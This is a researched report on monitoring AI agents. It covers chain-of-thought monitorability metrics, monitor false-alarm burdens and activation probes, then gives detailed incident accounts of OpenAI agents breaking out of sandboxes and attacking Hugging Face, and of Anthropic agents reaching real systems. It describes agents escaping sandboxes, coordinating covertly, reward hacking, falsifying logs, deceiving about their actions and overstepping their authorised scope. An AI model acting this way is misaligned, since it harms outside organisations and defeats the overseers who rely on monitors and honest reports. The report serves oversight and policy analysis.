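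*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that monitors have become the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally. It proposes that outsiders check several claims about a company's monitors, including that they cover every internal use, would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. The last claim needs checking because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, which could share the faults of the agents they watch. Coverage has already mattered. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its present monitor, had it been running in July 2026, would have alerted staff more than a day before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

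### Why the reasoning can reveal intent

A model may write down a plan to cheat because developers mostly reward reasoning models for good final answers, regardless of the reasoning that led to them. A model can therefore learn to keep objectionable material out of its answers while still writing it in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give examples from several experiments, such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

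The way models are built is also a reason to expect important reasoning to appear in the text. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which passes information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word or piece of a word. This limits how much reasoning the model can do in one pass. To do more, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, much as a person uses scratch paper for a long sum. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. People can usually understand the text because the model first learned to write from human language.

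On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning from habit, without needing to. Finding no sign of a harmful plan in the written reasoning is fairly reassuring if the plan needs long reasoning that the model cannot do without writing, but it is much weaker evidence if the model could have planned silently. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people trust agents with high-stakes work.

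Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential early study of such monitoring in March 2025. They found that monitors caught misbehaviour more effectively when they read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. They also warned developers that training a model against a chain-of-thought monitor can make its reasoning less informative, as one of Baker's colleagues explained in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

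The study showed that the reasoning of models at that time contained useful evidence, but later developers had to check whether this was still true of their own models.

### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) proposes evaluations of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of them. In each, a monitor sees the chain of thought and some context about the task, but not the final answer, and has to predict something about the model's behaviour.

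The evaluations ask for different kinds of prediction:

- In an intervention evaluation, researchers add something to the prompt that may influence the answer, such as a hint. The monitor has to tell whether it did.
- In a process evaluation, the monitor looks for the steps needed to solve a problem. One version uses physics questions with solution paths that experts have already mapped to particular theorems.
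- In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor predicts a feature of the final response from the reasoning alone.

In an intervention evaluation, a model that gives the hinted answer may have reached it without the hint, and the score should not penalize a monitor for failing to report an influence that did not exist. Researchers therefore run each question both with and without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out one way to score the results.

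Let *p*₁ be the share of runs that reach the target answer with the hint, and *p*₀ the share that reach it without. At least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the successful runs with the hint must owe their success to it. Let *m* be the share of those successful runs in which the monitor attributes the answer to the hint. The score is:

*m* ÷ [(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁], with a maximum of 1

Suppose a model reaches the target answer in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% without it. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 80 successes, or 75%. If the monitor attributes 60% of the successes to the hint, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. If it attributes only 30% to the hint, the score is 0.4.

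For outcome properties, researchers score a monitor by its g-mean, the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity (the square root of their product). Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so it scores zero. One with a sensitivity of 90% but a specificity of only 40% scores 60%.

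Other measures look for early signs of decline. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) includes a test of whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. Testing for this is useful because unreadable reasoning is an obvious problem, but the method does not test whether a clear explanation is true.

Some researchers have also questioned the argument from working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) rederives the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* and extends it to cases where a model cannot reach the answer without writing its reasoning. Even in those cases, monitors sometimes failed to identify a key influence on the answer, which the model may leave out of what it writes. Reasoning that shows nothing suspicious is therefore more reassuring when the model needed to write it, but it doesn't prove that nothing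 is wrong.

### Ten million actions and a hundred bad ones

A monitor can score well on these tests and still overwhelm the people who use it with false alarms. Bad actions are rare, so even if the monitor flags only a tiny fraction of harmless actions, false alarms will far outnumber real ones.

Imagine a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day, 100 of them bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

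90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

This monitor has a g-mean of about 95%, but more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the company needs about 105 people working eight-hour shifts every day. They would spend almost all their time reading about harmless actions, so they would probably become less careful.

The table shows how the burden changes with the false-alarm rate, if the monitor still catches 90 of the 100 bad actions.

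| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | Eight-hour shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,043 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% | 2 |

Few companies could hire enough reviewers for the first two rows, so they need a second check between the monitor and the reviewers. A slow, expensive model may cost too much to run on 10 million actions, but running it on 10,000 alarms would cost much less. Suppose this second monitor keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 81 true alarms and about 200 false ones, which three people could handle in a day. The second monitor also discards nine true alarms, so the system catches 81 of the 100 bad actions.

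These figures depend on the second monitor being able to tell apart cases that confused the first. If both monitors flag the same harmless actions, the second will remove fewer false alarms. It helps to give the second monitor different evidence, such as the full task history or the files the agent changed.

A person doesn't need to review every alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the agent can easily produce another action. Redoing 10,000 of 10 million actions would hardly slow the company down. But redoing an action doesn't explain why the agent tried something suspicious, so the company should still examine a sample of the alarms. An agent may take its next step within seconds, so unless software pauses it, a reviewer who opens the alarm an hour later will be too late to prevent an incident.

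Anthropic has published figures for a real system with a similar problem. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation straight after responding, giving the kind of harm involved, a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

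That false-positive rate is ten times the one in the example, so the priority score is useful because it lets reviewers start with the worst cases. However, the system looks for misuse by people, and misaligned agents may be harder to catch. The percentages also measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not count harm that both systems missed. The company says self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had not found.

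### Why systems are becoming harder to monitor

In May 2026 AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. They based this forecast partly on interviews with 25 experts. AISI then used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of them were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

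The clearest change was in how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reported, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving competition problems is different from planning sabotage. But the argument from working memory depends on models being unable to do long reasoning silently, and they can now do much more of it than earlier models could.

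Newer models were also better at controlling what they put in their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

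The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused at that rate in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions. The experiment therefore shows more about what a model can do against a limited monitor than about what it would do in normal use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

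OpenAI has reached a similar view of its own models. In an earlier post on its controllability research, it described their reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its researchers found that models reason better without writing their reasoning down when they are better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can make it better at controlling what it writes.

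These indirect measures may not track monitorability closely. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control over reasoning and monitorability varied with the task and the evaluation. Still, the evidence from AISI and OpenAI supports the same conclusion, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

### Monitors that read internal activity

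If models write down less of their thinking, developers can try to read it from their activations, the numbers a model computes as it works. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in those numbers. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while a model is working. A probe is fast enough to run at large scale, but it finds only the kind of behaviour its makers trained it to find.

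Tools that translate activations into ordinary language are more flexible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two together and reward close reconstructions, so the first copy has to put enough information into its description for the second to work from.

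Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which no monitor could have detected from the written reasoning. In a separate auditing game, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the training data of the model they were investigating.

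The descriptions can still be wrong, because the training rewards a close reconstruction and doesn't directly require the text to be true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. An investigator can run such checks on a few important cases, but a monitor can't easily run them on millions of actions.

Anthropic already uses such tools in production monitors. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's interpretability team now prioritises this work over seeking a complete account of how models function. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so for now they are an extra layer, mostly for developers, who control access to the activations.

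### Proposals to keep reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers protect the monitorability they already had. They proposed that developers agree on standard evaluations, publish the results in the documents that accompany new models, and consider the scores when training and releasing models. For example, a company that sees monitorability fall during training might go back to an earlier version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) adopted similar norms for the industry, advising developers to publish evaluations and, all else being equal, to avoid training the reasoning to "look nice".

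None of this is binding, and developers have a commercial reason to make reasoning less readable. Writing out every step takes time and computing power, and a model that did more of its thinking internally might perform as well at lower cost. Delaney and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem in which everyone may be better off if all developers keep reasoning readable, but a developer that does so alone may lose to its competitors.

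OpenAI's Astra model became a test of the problem in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also meant that it would reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identified the reported technique as "recurrent depth", in which a model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

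OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company therefore followed the recommendation to publish, but this did not prevent the decline, which is some evidence against the idea that openness alone will change what companies build.

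The measures needed beyond openness depend on how large the "monitorability tax" is compared with the benefit to society. Delaney and colleagues use this term for the cost to a developer of keeping its model monitorable. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement between companies may hold. If it is large, companies will have a strong reason to break the agreement, and governments may need domestic rules or an international agreement. Delaney and colleagues want governments to build the means of verification now, before they know which of these measures they will need.

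In the legal essay *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take the firmer position that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

There are good reasons to be cautious about a strict rule. Korbak and colleagues warn against preserving today's form of reasoning unconditionally. Training that acts directly on a model's reasoning might make the model much safer, and they think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return. A rule could also protect readable text that no longer reveals much. Delaney and colleagues recommend research on ways to monitor and control newer architectures in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail.

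Some lost monitorability may also be recoverable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so it avoids the problem of training against one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and all three improved. This suggests the tax could be lower than developers fear, but a method that works on deliberately degraded models may not work on a frontier model with a different architecture.

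In the meantime, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests that companies measure "opaque serial depth", roughly the number of steps a model can compute in sequence without writing anything readable. Companies would report this for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted test results, run their own experiments and report to the public, perhaps every six months.

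A developer might not have to show outsiders its architecture. Redwood Research thinks that interviews with employees, and a way for employees to report false claims to the outside experts, could be enough to verify the depth figures. Legislators could require developers to report these figures, and regulators would then learn of a new architecture while the developer could still easily abandon it.

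## The Hugging Face intrusion and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI already had tools to monitor its models' reasoning but did not use them on these tests. Some of its staff and security tools had detected related behaviour weeks earlier, but the tests continued. The incident is therefore as relevant to premise 4 (that findings change what companies do) as to premise 3 (early detection).

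### The intrusion

OpenAI used the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, since these would have hidden what the models could do. It confined each agent to a sandbox with no direct internet access and intended the agents to work separately. But the sandboxes shared an internal server for installing software, and the agents found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

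On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed chronology:

- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairing the shared server, which agents had already compromised once.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board on the server.
- **July 10:** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and posted them on the board.
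- **July 11:** Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers.
- **July 12:** They spread to more of the company's systems and collected passwords and keys.
- **July 13:** They copied private source code. The attack ended that day, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

In total, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6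 Sol, which was already public.

Most of the trouble started with impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They then assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would check how they had got each flag and reject any obtained by cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

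Some agents recognised that they were going too far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one whose reasoning ruled out "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. A few agents refused and left. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% soon took part.

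OpenAI was slow to discover its own role. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

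On July 19 a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, which agents were now attacking too. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. They learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them in response to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this detail from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

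### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The first known message on the shared server dates from May 12, during training. An agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking whether other agents had it. The table shows how the signs grew after that.

| Date | What agents did | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the shared server | An internal team, at about that time | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of it |
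| June 26–27 | Took administrator rights on the server and probed the internal network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff investigated and let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | A monitoring system, then incident responders | Staff took the server offline and repaired it; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI took no action |
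| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | A security tool, then incident responders | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |

Only the events of July 8 to 13 were mainly a failure to detect. OpenAI had reasoning monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but none on these evaluations. The evidence would have been easy to read. For example, one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board.

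OpenAI also missed a trend in training. When its researchers later reviewed a training run behind the main research model, they found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses as the run went on, and that some had earned rewards for it. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Developers have the most options for dealing with misalignment during training, but OpenAI measured this misalignment only after the model had attacked another company.

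On June 27, by contrast, the security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's report does not give their reasons, but they may have found the alarm hard to interpret because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

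The responders' findings were not widely shared either. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed or what communication between the agents might mean. Their team found that agents had administrator-level control of the server. It blocked the routes it knew about, removed the exposed credentials and told the server software's maker about the flaw. That was a reasonable response to a security hole, but OpenAI was still running models that had learned to look for such holes, and they found another within about a day of the restart.

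OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood even the Hugging Face attack primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. A team that sees a security issue can close the gap and restart the test, while a team that suspects misalignment has a reason to keep the model switched off until it knows why the model looked for a gap.

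There is also evidence that OpenAI's top executives were warned. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, which reports that two employees emailed the executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. If the account is right, people in charge chose to test without proper monitoring because they were under commercial pressure.

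OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, and its blog post of the same day says "should have". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report leaves out what OpenAI's employees were thinking. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision of June 27 was a misjudgment by a few people on call or followed the company's rules.

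### OpenAI's claim about its production safeguards

OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the activity. Its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have marked the ExploitGym work as unsafe. In a new test, giving agents the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An "auto-review" model, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have done the same and given staff more than a day's warning.

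METR also thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but the claim about the filters is the least useful because they would have blocked the test too, which is why OpenAI had turned them off. The other safeguards are more relevant because a company could run them during a hacking test and still measure what the model can do, at least if the safeguards only watched for actions outside the test.

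The evidence for these measures comes from OpenAI's own experiments, some of which it calls preliminary. OpenAI had also studied the incident to improve its reasoning monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the monitor's success on the same incident is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one. Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough at this scale. Applied crudely to the 700 attackers, it would leave seven. They would have had far less help from one another, but a single agent started the message board, and the attack might not have needed hundreds.

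Nor does a flag stop anything by itself. OpenAI received one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and kept the test running.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had planned on two days, but they reported gaps in their data and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. To check for missing material, they randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

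OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the earlier signs in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's response. The investigators could explain the agents' behaviour in detail, but they had no mandate to ask why people had let the tests continue. The public has OpenAI's account and reporters' findings on that question.

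OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, apart from the terms of the investigation. It limited the public report to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except for redactions noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

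Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it, although it saw no specific case of this.

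The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mostly because they expected the scorer to read them, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some said the work did not count as independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back after the next incident. One critic compared the terms unfavourably with those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require AI companies to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

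METR's report anticipates much of this. It says that METR depends on good relations with companies, that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that these concerns affected "judgment calls" in drafting and negotiating redactions. METR still stands by its substantive conclusions and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

The reply is candid, but it concedes the critics' main point, since the investigators had to weigh OpenAI's goodwill only because they needed it. Still, the report written under these terms was not flattering. It described how agents recruited one another into an attack that many of them had recognised as wrong, and it gave a different motive from OpenAI's first announcement, which said the models wanted the test solutions. The investigation's scope was a bigger weakness, because the investigators arrived after the damage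 and could not examine the decision. An evaluator already embedded in OpenAI in June might have learned of the alarm in time to object.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made several changes after the incident, some of which were still in progress when it published its report:

- **Monitoring of reasoning:** OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. By November it covered every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.
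- **Alert times:** The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
- **Stopping a run:** If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.
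- **Isolation:** High-risk tests have no route to the open internet, and two independent sets of network controls surround them.
- **Authority:** A new protocol will say which teams must hear about misaligned behaviour, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.
- **Training:** OpenAI is expanding rewards for models that report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August.

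The rule on pausing is probably the most important change, because a serious alert now stops a test unless someone can show that the alarm is false. In June, a test continued unless someone decided to stop it. The alarm of June 27 was real and staff had correctly traced its cause, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test.

The rule would also have helped on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine underlying their environment. The agents got the secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Even if staff had used the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 to decide, they would have paused the tests more than an hour and a half before the agents got the secrets.

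However, the pause applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI decides which those are. Because any unresolved alert can now delay expensive work, staff will be under some pressure to classify fewer alerts as severe. The company can also change the rule at any time.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its past tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case from January 2026, which apparently nobody at the company had known about for about seven months. In all four cases, a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it was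 in a simulation.

On October 9 Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of model behaviour: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the effects were minimal and the behaviour was much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

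These cases are worrying for a different reason. The ones Anthropic describes in detail arose in ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents did much the same with their impossible tasks. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

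Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures were in place. The halt was much broader than what OpenAI ordered in June or early July and followed much less serious harm, but Anthropic already had the Hugging Face attack as a warning.

### Reporting duties and the power to halt

A law requiring companies to promptly report harm done to outsiders would have changed little at OpenAI. The company connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and announced it the next day, a week after the attack had ended. To help prevent such an attack, a reporting duty would have to cover loss of control inside the company, before anyone outside is hurt. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days that agents had taken over an internal server, the deadline, counting from July 5, would have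 been July 8, three days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI did warn the maker of the server software on July 6, but its chronology lists no report to a regulator at that point.

The duty would also have to cover models that are not for sale. OpenAI (2026) first described the main model as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was an internal prototype the company had never intended to release. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover it. A rule that applies only when a company puts a model on the market would not have covered any of these events.

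A report alone would not have stopped the tests, because its recipient would also have needed the authority to halt them. In practice, OpenAI's staff and executives held that authority, and some of them were trying to meet a release date. State officials became involved only afterwards. Sabin reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and that other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Officials can use such powers to establish who knew what, and the prospect of facing them may make executives more careful next time.

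Anthropic's cases call for a different kind of duty. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August, so it could not have told the affected organisation any earlier. If the deadline for reporting starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely checks its logs can stay within the law for months. Legislators could instead require developers to keep records of every test of an agent, including supposedly sealed-off tests, and to review them within a fixed time. Separately, Anthropic itself decided to suspend internet access, and it will also decide when the new safeguards are good enough to restore it.

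## Withholding or restricting a model: GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos

Premise 4 was that findings from technical measures change what companies build or release. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's findings had very little effect on what it built or released. Two other decisions in 2026 support the premise better. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests.

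Anthropic was mainly worried about misuse, and OpenAI about misalignment. Choosing users carefully helps against misuse but much less against misalignment, because an agent can overstep its instructions even when its user is honest.

### The range of release choices

Developers have several options between deleting a model and giving it to everyone.

| Release choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can do later |
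|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Retrain or delete it |
| Internal only | The developer's staff | Monitor, pause or withdraw it |
| Approved users | People and organisations the developer has vetted | Block requests and close accounts |
| Public interface | Anyone who signs up | The same, but knowing less about each user |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Very little |

OpenAI experimented with these choices as early as 2019. When it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for the time, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so the staged release gave OpenAI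 about six months in which nobody else offered an equivalent.

In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described a more lasting arrangement, which he called "structured access". The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it remotely, so it can limit what they do with the model and make it harder to modify or copy. Most leading American models now work this way. The developer still has to decide how much to allow and which users to trust.

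### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on September 28, reported that the company had dropped the plan. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that it was worse than the previous model in two respects.

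The first was deception. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a database, and the agent deletes some records it should have asked about. If the agent reports the deletion, the user can restore the records from a backup, but otherwise the user may not notice until the backup is gone too.

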